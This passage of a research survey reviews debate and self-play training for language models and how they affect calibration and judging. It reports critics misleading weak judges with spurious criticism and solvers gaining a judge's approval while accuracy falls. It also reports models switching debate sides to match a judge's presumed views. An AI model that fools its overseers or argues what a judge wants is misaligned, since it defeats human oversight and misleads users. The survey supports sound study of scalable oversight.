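Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which the solver's accuracy also rose but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious criticism. They attribute part of the difference to how easy the problems were. The model in that experiment could already solve most of them, so the researchers running it had to limit how much the model reasoned to leave room for improvement.

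Alice's solutions can improve even while the judge gets worse, as long as the judge still ranks solutions better than chance. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge's votes are then badly miscalibrated, because it rejects most of the right solutions. But a right solution still earns an average reward of 0.20 and a wrong one 0.05. A training method that compares Alice's solutions with each other subtracts the overall level of reward and keeps the difference of 0.15, so it continues to favor right solutions. The votes don't have to match how often solutions are right for this to work, but a user who read them as probabilities would be seriously misled.

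### Whether the critic has to be trained

Debate is supposed to work because each player adapts to the other. Kenton and colleagues looked for this by matching versions of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Later versions of Bob did better against the same Alice for roughly the first quarter of training, as did later versions of Alice against the same Bob for about the first 40%. After those points, neither improved consistently. In preliminary runs with a critic that didn't learn, debate did no better than training Alice alone, so they conclude that training the two players together is essential.

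In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, reached a less favorable result without training models. The group sampled many responses and selected those the judge scored highest. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution, and 20 replies to each criticism. A weaker open model judged whether each solution was correct, and the score was the probability it gave the token "yes" relative to "no".

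The strength of selection is easy to adjust. If one draws n solutions at random from a pool of N, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best, the solution ranked i from the bottom wins with probability

(i ÷ N)ⁿ − ((i − 1) ÷ N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no better solution is drawn, and the second is the chance that every solution drawn is worse. With 50 solutions and 10 draws, the judge's favorite is selected about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. The group selected criticisms in a similar way, choosing those that lowered the judge's score most.

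The main experiment used 28 difficult questions on programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. When the group selected programs by the judge's opinion alone, stronger selection raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, much as in the training runs without Bob. Showing the judge a criticism removed this effect and also helped with the proofs. Adding a reply to the criticism improved accuracy further on programs and puzzles but reduced it on proofs.

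However, selecting the strongest criticisms made no significant difference compared with using ordinary ones. A follow-up analysis of the same data separated two reasons why extra criticisms might help. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary criticisms reduced noise and improved accuracy a lot. Picking the most damaging criticism, as an opponent trying to win would, added little, except perhaps on programs when a reply was allowed.

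This is a null result with wide margins of error, and Arcadia Alignment says it doesn't settle whether stronger critics help, hurt or make no difference. Selection did help on five of the ten programming questions, because the strongest critics found an input that made the program fail. On another question, no critic could find such an input, and selection reduced accuracy.

One of the group's examples shows that a winning argument can contain a false claim. The problem is to find the average number of steps a random walk on a star-shaped network takes to visit every point. For a star with just two outer points, the proposed formula gives 6. A weaker critic also calculated 6, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critic calculated 4 and declared the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. The correct number is 5, because the walk takes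 one step to reach the first outer point and an average of four more to reach the other. The stronger critic was right to reject the formula, and the judge's verdict improved, but anyone who relied on the critic's calculation would have learned a false number.

The disagreement about training the critic may come from what each method can detect. Selection works on one question at a time, so it can't produce a trick that Alice gradually learns to use on all questions. A critic may need to adapt to that kind of hacking. Arcadia Alignment makes a similar point about the limits of its method. Kenton and colleagues, however, relied on preliminary runs for their conclusion about critics that don't learn. Full training runs that differed only in whether Bob learned would be better evidence than either study.

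### When a judge can use a critic

Whether a critic helps also depends on the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this without any training. A strong model solved a problem, and a second copy said whether it agreed with the solution and argued for its view. A weaker model then judged the solution. Unlike Bob, this critic could agree, and no reward depended on winning.

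*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured verdicts with macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions. A judge who accepts everything when 60% of solutions are right has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 0.375. The researcher Julian Michael objected that this measure favors judges who accept and reject about equally often, so it could make debate look better than it is. In response, the paper included ordinary accuracy, which also improved significantly wherever the paper had reported a benefit. Most of these improvements were smaller than those in macro-F1, at 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points.

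That later report also added mathematics problems. The table gives macro-F1 when the judge saw only the solution, when the solver also defended it, and when a critic took part as well.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | With solver's defense | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
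| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

The researchers count five of the eight pairs as successes because debate did significantly better than the solver's defense alone. In one of the five, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution. The solver's defense had made the judge's verdicts worse, and adding the critic only reversed that effect. In the other four, the judge did better with debate than with the solution alone.

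Elasky and colleagues conclude from the first five pairs they tested, on logic and code, that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge checked the claims in at least 91% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. In the other two, it did so in 31% and 53%. The study can't show which condition matters more, because it covers only five pairs and both conditions failed together in two of them. Most of the benefit came from accepting fewer wrong solutions, which is valuable in training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the mistake. Later rounds of argument made almost no difference.

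Even judges that benefited relied heavily on the critic. On code, the judge paired with Qwen3.5-122B had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Recall is the share of cases in one class, such as correct solutions, that a judge labels correctly. Part of the drop must occur because critics get harder problems wrong, but the researchers suspect that the judge was often "rubber stamping" the critic's view.

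This matters for training because a judge who follows the critic's verdict is only as accurate as that verdict. The critics in this study gave informative verdicts because they could agree. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, training removed nearly all of Bob's concessions. A judge who followed his verdicts would have rejected almost every solution, so the actual judge must have used the content of his criticism or its own reasoning to stay accurate. The benefits that Elasky and colleagues measured may therefore disappear when critics are trained with a reward for winning.

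### Training a player to give probabilities

Prover-estimator debate is the version in which Bob has to state probabilities, and in theory he does best when they are accurate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play it. The questions were about long passages of text, and the basic claim in each debate was that a particular answer was correct. Alice, the prover, again broke claims down for Bob, the estimator, to assess. A stronger model replaced the human oracle and judged whether the last remaining claim was true, taking the majority vote of several checks.

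Both players started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. Training ran for up to 100 rounds. In each round, Bob trained on the latest debates with supervised learning to reduce his Brier score against the oracle's labels. Every fifth round, Alice trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and earned rewards for finding subclaims on which Bob's probabilities were wrong and for reaching the right answer.

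Neither player learned much. Bob's Brier score fluctuated between rounds without steadily improving, and his accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far she had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. Versions with three and eight billion parameters showed the same pattern. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, Bob gave every subclaim a probability close to 50%, even though he could read the passage. Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

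Probabilities near 50% aren't necessarily miscalibrated, as Ann's forecasts show. Guan and Hou don't report calibration and discrimination separately, so the failure may have been mostly in discrimination. In theory, Alice should have profited from such uninformative probabilities and so pushed Bob to improve. But she hardly changed, so Bob never faced an opponent who could exploit his errors.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between incentives and learning. The theory describes how the players behave once each responds well to the other, but not whether training will get them there. In their account, the problems reinforced one another: incoherent subclaims made the oracle's labels noisy, noisy labels kept Bob from learning, and Bob's erratic probabilities gave Alice no clear signal about what to exploit. They argue that the problem is structural and not just a result of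 using small models, but their evidence can't establish that because their largest model had only eight billion parameters and the debates were short. The experiments do show that the right incentives aren't enough when the players can't yet do the basic tasks.

The result also provides little evidence on whether competition harms calibration. In the theoretical protocol, Bob loses whatever Alice gains, but in this experiment he was trained with a strictly proper score that didn't depend on Alice's reward. She could affect him only by choosing the claims he assessed. Noisy labels and a weak model are more likely than rivalry to explain why his probabilities didn't improve under this absolute reward.

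Guan and Hou propose training the estimator on clear claims with reliable labels until its Brier score improves on new claims, and only then letting the prover compete with it. This would also be a better test of the effect of competition. If a calibrated estimator became less calibrated once the prover started searching for its errors, the competition would be the likely cause.

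## Self-play: what winning against a copy of oneself measures

Debate training is self-play when one model argues both sides. Board and card games are a cleaner test of how self-play affects a model's probabilities, because the reward depends on who won under the rules rather than on a judge's opinion.

### Why the win rate stays near one half

When a model plays both sides of a game, one side's win is the other's loss. Averaged over the two sides, its reward is always zero and its win rate, with draws counted as half, is always 50%, however well it plays. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the training objective for one side at a time and treats the other side's moves as fixed. The model can then learn from each game, but its win rate still does not measure its skill, because the opponent improves along with it.

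Matches against earlier versions recover some of this information. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model on three simple games and compared it with the version from 16 training steps earlier. The newer version won 52.3% of games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. These small advantages can add up. Suppose every version beats the one 16 steps before it 51.5% of the time. If skill lies on a single scale, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the odds multiply, and the version at step 384 would beat the original about 81% of the time. However, distinguishing a win rate of 51.5% from one of 50% with reasonable confidence takes more than 4,000 games.

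Skill doesn't always lie on a single scale, either. Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors switches from always playing rock to always playing paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it every time, yet the player ends up where it started. Matching each new version against all of its predecessors would reveal the cycle, but not a weakness that none of them could exploit.

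### Win estimates that are right at home

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play, and the open-source Go program KataGo learns in much the same way. KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo uses both to search through possible continuations before it moves. After each self-play game, training adjusts the value head to predict the actual result.

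KataGo's reward for playing well depends on its opponent, but its win estimates are scored against game results. If KataGo wins 70 of 100 self-play games from similar positions, a proper score favors an estimate of 70%, and a higher estimate would not help it win. One would therefore expect its estimates to be well calibrated on self-play games. But because KataGo plays both sides of those games, training does little to make the estimates accurate in positions it never reaches against itself, or against an opponent who continues differently from KataGo.

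Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo itself. With 4,096 visits per move (roughly the number of positions it examines), KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the new opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. Even with ten million visits, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. The same opponent loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by being strong at Go in general.

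KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the decisive loss. An estimate calibrated to these games would have started at about 3%. Wang and colleagues also found that, in the games KataGo lost, the log loss of its estimates stayed well above the self-play level until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. Looking only at lost games hardly affects the result here because KataGo lost nearly every game, though it would generally make any optimistic forecaster look bad.

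KataGo misjudged the position as well as the opponent. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, it still predicted victory with high confidence many moves after it had irreversibly lost. The 99% therefore can't be explained solely as an estimate of how often KataGo would win from that position against itself. The opponent's network, which learned by a similar method but from games against KataGo, gave less confident estimates that changed more slowly. This suggests that the error came more from the choice of training games than from the learning method.

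Average calibration can hide a failure of this kind. Suppose KataGo estimates a 99% chance of winning from each of 1,000 ordinary positions and wins from 990 of them. It then plays ten games against the specially trained opponent, again estimates 99%, and loses all ten. Its overall win rate is 990 out of 1,010, or about 98%, so its calibration error over the whole set is about one percentage point.

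### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions like those where it had made mistakes. The original opponent won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version trained this way, but after the opponent was trained further, it won 47% of its games against the same version.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two other defenses.

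| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a freshly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, with more training on such positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with positions from newer opponents added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of training against new opponents | 512 | 81% |
| A Go program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The third row shows that tests against past opponents can mislead. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest opponent and then trained the opponent against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat every earlier opponent, typically losing only a few percent of games. Yet a new opponent trained with less than 5% as much computing power beat it 81% of the time. When KataGo searched more, using 4,096 visits, that opponent won only 4% of games. But the last opponent in the series,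 which had trained against the final KataGo, still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

Changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and way of choosing moves may have little incentive to explore unusual positions. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, but they did not test this, and self-play remains a likely but unproven cause. Their main results are win rates, which measure how often the repaired programs lost, but not whether the programs' win estimates became more cautious.

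### Language models that learn from games

Liu and colleagues trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified poker with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game. The model played both sides and received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The researchers adjusted each result by subtracting a running average for the same game and side, to allow for advantages such as moving first, but didn't divide by a standard deviation. Without the subtraction, training became unstable and the model stopped writing out its reasoning.

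The skills carried over to questions unrelated to the games. On eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7%. The gains from self-play were smaller for models that had already had more training. The average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, rose from 23.9% to 25.9%.

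Win rate is a poor measure of what a model has learned, as another comparison shows. Liu and colleagues trained one model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and another through self-play. The first model's win rate against Gemini rose from zero to 62.5%. The self-play model's win rate against a recent version of itself stayed between 50% and 53%, but it improved more on the reasoning tests. This is probably because the first model learned to exploit one opponent's habits, while the self-play model kept facing new difficulties.

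Matches against an opponent that took no part in training are more informative, though they can also mislead. Across six games, three of them new to the model, self-play raised the average win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash from 18.7% to 59.5%. But before self-play, the model had done worse at tic-tac-toe and poker than a player making random moves, so part of the improvement probably came from learning to make legal moves.

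A card player needs some sense of probability, and the trained models did write out expected values more often. Winning doesn't require accurate probabilities, however. In one recorded hand of Kuhn poker, folding would cost the model 1 chip, and calling would win or lose 2. With a probability p of having the better card, calling is the better choice if

2p − 2(1 − p) > −1

which is true whenever p is above 25%. A player who believes 30% and one who believes 95% both call and receive the same reward, much as with rewards for right answers.

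Li and colleagues' system, GameSmith, extends this approach to more games. A language model writes each game inside a template, and it can't change the template's code for hidden information and rewards. A different model then programs the same rules independently, and the researchers discard the game if the two versions ever give different results. This produced 26 games in addition to the three from SPIRAL.

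Most of Qwen3-4B-Base's improvement came before it had played any games. It initially averaged 45.5% on 13 reasoning tests. Training it to imitate the larger Qwen3-32B playing the games against itself raised this to 62.5%, and self-play then raised it to 64.9%. On three other models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. The choice of baseline, the amount subtracted from each reward, mattered about as much as the self-play. With SPIRAL's running averages, Qwen3-4B-Base reached only 62.7%, because each average covers a single variant of a game and most variants came up only a few times. Li and colleagues instead combined the average result of the current plays with a prediction based on similar games.

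Neither project's main results measure calibration. Both show that self-play can make a model right more often, but not whether or how it changed the accuracy of the model's confidence. A simple experiment would be to ask the model how sure it is of its answers to the reasoning tests, before and after training. Until someone does this, KataGo's win estimates are the more direct evidence about self-play and probabilities, because they come from an output that training scored against real game results, which the language models didn't have.

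### A preference model as referee

Self-play can also use a referee with opinions. In self-play preference optimization (SPPO), a language model writes several answers to a prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each would beat the others. SPPO is meant to cope with preferences that go in a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no single scale of rewards can represent. It trains the language model to reduce

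(ln(π(y) ÷ π_t(y)) − (P − 0.5) ÷ β)²

where π_t(y) is the probability of answer y before the current round of training, π(y) is its new probability, and P is its estimated win rate. An answer with a win rate of 50% should keep its probability. The further P is from 50%, the harder the training pushes.

The method therefore depends on accurate win rates. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, found that a commonly used preference model, PairRM, often declared a confident winner between two answers that meant almost the same thing. The language model then had to learn a large difference where there was hardly any. Their correction pulls the win rate toward 50% according to the similarity S of the two answers, which a separate small model measures:

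corrected P = 0.5 + (1 − S) × (P − 0.5)

If PairRM gives an answer a 90% win rate and the similarity is 0.95, the corrected figure is 52%, so the push is only a twentieth as strong. The two win rates still add up to 100% and the same answer still wins, but with less confidence. S-SPPO also trains the model to keep its internal representations of the two answers apart.

The table compares the methods on Llama-3-8B after one and three rounds of training. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers over GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length.

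| Test | SPPO, round 1 | SPPO, round 3 | S-SPPO, round 1 | S-SPPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 35.7% | 44.8% | 38.2% | 47.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 31.0% | 29.8% | 30.0% | 31.5% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.01 | 7.93 | 8.03 | 8.22 |

Ordinary SPPO's scores fell slightly on two of the tests as training went on, while S-SPPO's did not. The corrected win rates account for about half of the final difference on AlpacaEval, since using them alone gave 46.2%. The gains are modest, and the AlpacaEval and MT-Bench scores themselves come from judge models.

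Chen and colleagues call their correction calibration, but it differs from a forecaster's calibration. For near-identical answers, 50% would be the right figure only if people split evenly between them, which Chen and colleagues didn't check. A single "not" can make a true answer false with almost no change in wording, and people might then prefer the true one nearly every time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem for mathematics and code, and point out that in such cases their method weakens the push but never reverses it. They also calibrate the training targets rather than the language model's confidence in its answers, which their experiments don't measure.

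### When agreement replaces truth

Some methods use no outside judge. In R-Zero, as *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes it, a model generates its own questions and treats its most common answer to each as correct. The reward is relative, but an answer earns it by agreeing with the model's other answers instead of beating them. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, trains one model to set questions and another to solve them. The question-setter gets a higher reward when the solver's eight sampled answers show more uncertainty. This keeps the questions challenging, but it also favors questions on which the majority answer is least reliable.

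A majority vote over a model's answers is usually right more often than a single attempt, but using it as the reward can reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 eight times and gets 406 five times and the correct 408 three times. Training rewards 406, so the model might give that answer in seven of its next eight attempts, and later in all eight. Agreement has then risen from 63% to 100% on a wrong answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the model's most likely answer drives its probability toward 1 whether or not it is right.

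Agreement among a model's repeated answers is a useful measure of its confidence. Before training, a five-to-three split would have been a fair warning that the majority answer might be wrong, but training the model to agree with itself removes that warning.

Several experiments show this happening:

- In *AERO* (2026), a model wrote its own problems over five rounds. By the last round, only 35% of the majority answers matched those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that served as a stand-in for an answer key.
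- *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports that majority-vote training on supplied questions turned hesitant guesses into confident, unanimous errors, and the accuracy of the rewards fell to about 40%.
- *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that answered "0" to unrelated science questions. Its written reasoning had reached the correct results, but the unanimous zeros earned the full reward.

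Majority-vote training often improves accuracy before such failures appear. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that rewards of this kind reinforce the answers a model already tends to give. They help while the model's confident answers tend to be correct, but every such method tested eventually collapsed. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of how closely majority-vote rewards can track verified ones, though it too describes the conditions for success as unsettled.

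None of those three experiments gives an ECE for confidence. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, do report it, for models that trained on supplied questions without an answer key. Each model stated a confidence c with its answer and received an additional reward of

−(c − share of votes for that answer)²

This is the Brier reward with the vote in place of the correct answer. If six of eight votes go to 406, the reward is highest for stating 75% confidence in it, even though 406 is wrong. To keep the votes and the confidence from driving each other up, Zhang and colleagues took both the majority answer and the vote shares from a slowly updated record that began with the untrained model's answers. They expected that without this delay, a model could settle on one wrong answer with nearly 100% confidence.

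After training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose from 22% to 31%, its ECE fell from 0.753 to 0.120 and its AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.88. The untrained model was extremely overconfident, and its votes, which were split on many hard problems, were a far better guide to whether it was right than its stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues prove that the vote-based Brier penalty differs from the ideal one by at most twice the average gap between vote shares and the real chances of being right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that more training data does not necessarily reduce the errors when the majority is systematically wrong.

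The gap was much larger on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The same method reduced ECE there from 0.906 to 0.352, but the model answered only 3.5% of the questions correctly. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was still about 39%.

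## Observed confidence of debaters and judges, in models and in people

Most experiments that train debaters don't record the debaters' confidence. Other studies have asked models and people how confident they were during or around a debate, without training anyone. These studies found a lot of overconfidence, but few can show what caused it.

### When both sides expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten language models debate policy questions in pairs. Each debate had three rounds, and after each round both models privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. Each version of the experiment had 60 debates. In the main version, the average rating rose from 72.9% after the first round to 83.3% after the last.

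These ratings were too high, whoever won the debates. Each debate has one winner and one loser, so debaters win half the time overall, and calibrated ratings would average 50% in every round. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average success, so it was at least 0.23 at first and at least 0.33 at the end.

In 61.7% of the debates, both models put their chance of winning at 75% or more. A single debate like this is possible even between calibrated debaters, although Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible. Suppose two people each draw a card numbered from 1 to 100 and see only their own, and the higher card wins. If one draws 80 and the other draws 85, they are right to put their chances of winning at about 80% and 85%, even though one of them will lose.

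However, calibrated players can't both be this confident very often. The 61.7% is 37 of 60 debates, and losers gave half of the 74 ratings of 75% or more in those debates. Even if one model gave such a rating and won in each of the other 23 debates, winners would have given only 60 of the 97 high ratings, or 62%, when calibration requires at least 75%. By the same arithmetic, calibrated debaters can both be at 75% or more in at most a third of their debates. In the card game, this happens in about one game in sixteen. The ratings as a whole were therefore miscalibrated, although this can't be shown from any single debate.

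Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves. The models' average confidence that they would win rose from 64.1% to 75.2% over the debate. When the models were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence started at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%. They evidently used this information at the start, so a fixed habit of writing high numbers can't fully explain their initial overconfidence. Such a habit may still have contributed to the higher ratings in the other versions of the experiment, since preference training can push stated confidence toward the top of the scale.

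The study doesn't show that competitive training causes overconfidence, because it didn't compare models trained in different ways. The same models might have been just as overconfident about a task without an opponent. The ratings also measure how confident debaters were of winning, which can differ from how confident they were that their position was true. A debater could be 90% sure of persuading the judge to support a policy and only 30% sure that the policy would work, and both numbers could be well calibrated.

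### Student debaters and experience

People who debate also overestimate their chances. In *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance*, Meer and Van Wesep compared American university debaters' predictions of success with the results of their rounds. According to Prasad and Nguyen, the average prediction was 65%, with a standard deviation of 35 points, so some students must have expected to lose.

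Experienced debaters were still overconfident, but their predictions were more accurate. In a hypothetical example, a novice and a veteran each have an 80% chance of winning in half their rounds and a 20% chance in the other half. The novice predicts 65% every time, while the veteran predicts 95% for the easier rounds and 35% for the harder ones. Both overestimate their chances by 15 percentage points on average, but the veteran's Brier score is 0.18 and the novice's is 0.27 (lower is better), because the veteran distinguishes easier rounds from harder ones.

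Meer and Van Wesep tested a theory that overconfidence persists because confidence improves performance. Their findings fit the theory but also fit other explanations. For example, students who expect to lose may be more likely to give up debating, which would leave an overconfident group of experienced debaters. Comparing predictions with debate results doesn't show whether competing made anyone more confident.

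### Beliefs that follow an assigned side

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. Organizers randomly assigned the debaters to argue for or against a motion and gave them 15 minutes to prepare, without researching the topic. The debaters answered questions before learning the motion, after preparing, and after the hour-long debate but before hearing who had won.

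For some questions, debaters estimated the probability that a statement helpful to one side was true. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, one such statement was that more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. Debaters also estimated the probability that their side would win at least half of the other debates on the same motion. Leaving out their own debate separated their view of the case's strength from their confidence in their own ability.

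The researchers used a lottery to reward accuracy. A debater's chance of winning the prize was 1 minus the Brier penalty, so reporting honestly gave debaters the best chance of winning.

Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups' beliefs about the facts were the same on average. After preparing, debaters arguing for the motion gave facts that supported it a probability 7.2 percentage points higher than debaters arguing against it did. They also put the chance that the side supporting the motion would win the other debates 5.9 points higher. Each effect is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and roughly a fifth of the average effect in earlier laboratory studies. A third measure, how debaters divided money between charities, showed no clear effect before the debate.

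Hearing the other side hardly narrowed the gaps, which after the debate were about 5 points in beliefs about facts and about 8 in confidence. The debaters could list more arguments for the other side than before, so inattention doesn't explain why the gaps persisted. In the two online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues randomly varied the prize between €5 and €50. The larger prize didn't reduce the effect on beliefs about facts, and any reduction in the effect on confidence was too small to distinguish from chance. More experienced debaters showed a smaller shift in their beliefs about facts, but not in their confidence.

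Random assignment makes the tournaments better evidence about causes than the study of models. The two groups of debaters started out alike, so the gap between them after preparation must come from the sides they were given. The 50% benchmark shows that the models' ratings were too high, but not why. The gap also shows miscalibration about facts, not just about winning. A survey result doesn't depend on which side someone argues, so the two groups' average probabilities can't both match how often the statements were true, and at least one group was off by 3.6 points or more.

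The experiment compares the two sides with each other, though, not with people who weren't competing. The gap appeared before the opponents spoke, so someone who spent 15 minutes writing a one-sided essay might have shifted just as much. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the effect to debaters thinking harder about arguments for their own side and not fully allowing for this when judging the facts. The evidence therefore points more to advocacy than to rivalry as the cause.

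The same design would work well for language models. Researchers could assign sides at random and ask each model for the probability of relevant facts before and after it writes its arguments. By comparing a model trained to win debates with one trained on an answer key, they could also measure how much the training contributed to any change.

### Models that argue against their own views

In the tournaments, debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side received higher scores. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, looked for a similar pattern in four language models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, using moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. To identify each model's beliefs, they asked it every question five times and took the most common answer. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed,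 which left 145 of the original 300.

Before some of the debates, the models could choose which side to defend. When the prompt described a judge who would probably disagree with a model's own view, the model often switched to the judge's side. Without such a description, the models rarely argued against their earlier answers. The two GPT models switched more often when they faced an opponent, while Claude and Gemini switched more often when they argued alone. The prompt told the models to win by convincing the judge, so a model's choice of side didn't reliably show what it believed, even without the kind of training that taught critics to stop conceding.

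In the debates, all four models won more often when they argued for what they had said they believed. They may often have won because the judge already agreed with them. The judge was also a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it probably shared many of the debaters' views. Most models would say, for example, that a judge shouldn't take a bribe. When both sides spoke at the same time, the judge's verdicts on a given question agreed about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. The wins might also mean that sincere arguments are more convincing, which would support the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

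A second test fits this explanation. Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments for clarity, relevance and use of evidence, and preferred those that went against the debater's own beliefs. The debaters may have worked harder on positions they didn't hold, or needed to. Since these questions have no correct answers, neither test can show whether debate rewards truth. The tests do show that the more persuasive side can have the worse arguments, so neither persuasiveness nor argument quality would be a safe measure of how strongly a model believes what it argues.

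### How debates change the judge's confidence

A judge's confidence matters too, because a person who uses a debate to check an answer must decide how much to trust the result. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) measured judges' confidence in five experiments with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. Participants chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a consultant that argued for one of the statements, and answered again. The researchers also ran the experiments with language models as judges.

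| Judge | Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| People | Consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 86.0 | 84.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultant | 84.4% | 76.6% | 85.1 | 81.5 |

People became more confident with either a debate or a consultant, but more accurate only with a debate. If one reads the ratings as probabilities, average overconfidence fell from 17 to 10 percentage points with a debate and rose from 6 to 25 with a consultant. That reading is approximate because the scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so someone guessing between the two statements might have answered 0 instead of 50.

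The comparison between debate and consultant is also less certain than it looks. The 92 people who read a debate started below chance, so they had more room to improve than the 80 who questioned a consultant. The two groups' final accuracies differ by 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The evidence that confidence rose without any gain in accuracy is clearer. The consultant had no rival, and its listeners ended up the most overconfident. Competition between speakers may therefore protect a judge's calibration even if it does not improve the speakers' own.

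People's confidence after reading a debate helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but their highest ratings were too high. Of all the judgments people made after reading a debate on the same question, including those from experiments where a group discussion followed, 61.3% were correct. Among those with a confidence of at least 75, 74.0% were correct. Raising the threshold to 85 left about a quarter of the judgments, of which 75.0% were correct.

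Language models reacted differently. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after both procedures, though the drop after debate could be due to chance. Its confidence fell by less than its accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after a debate, but its average stated confidence, like that of three other commercial models, changed by less than one point.

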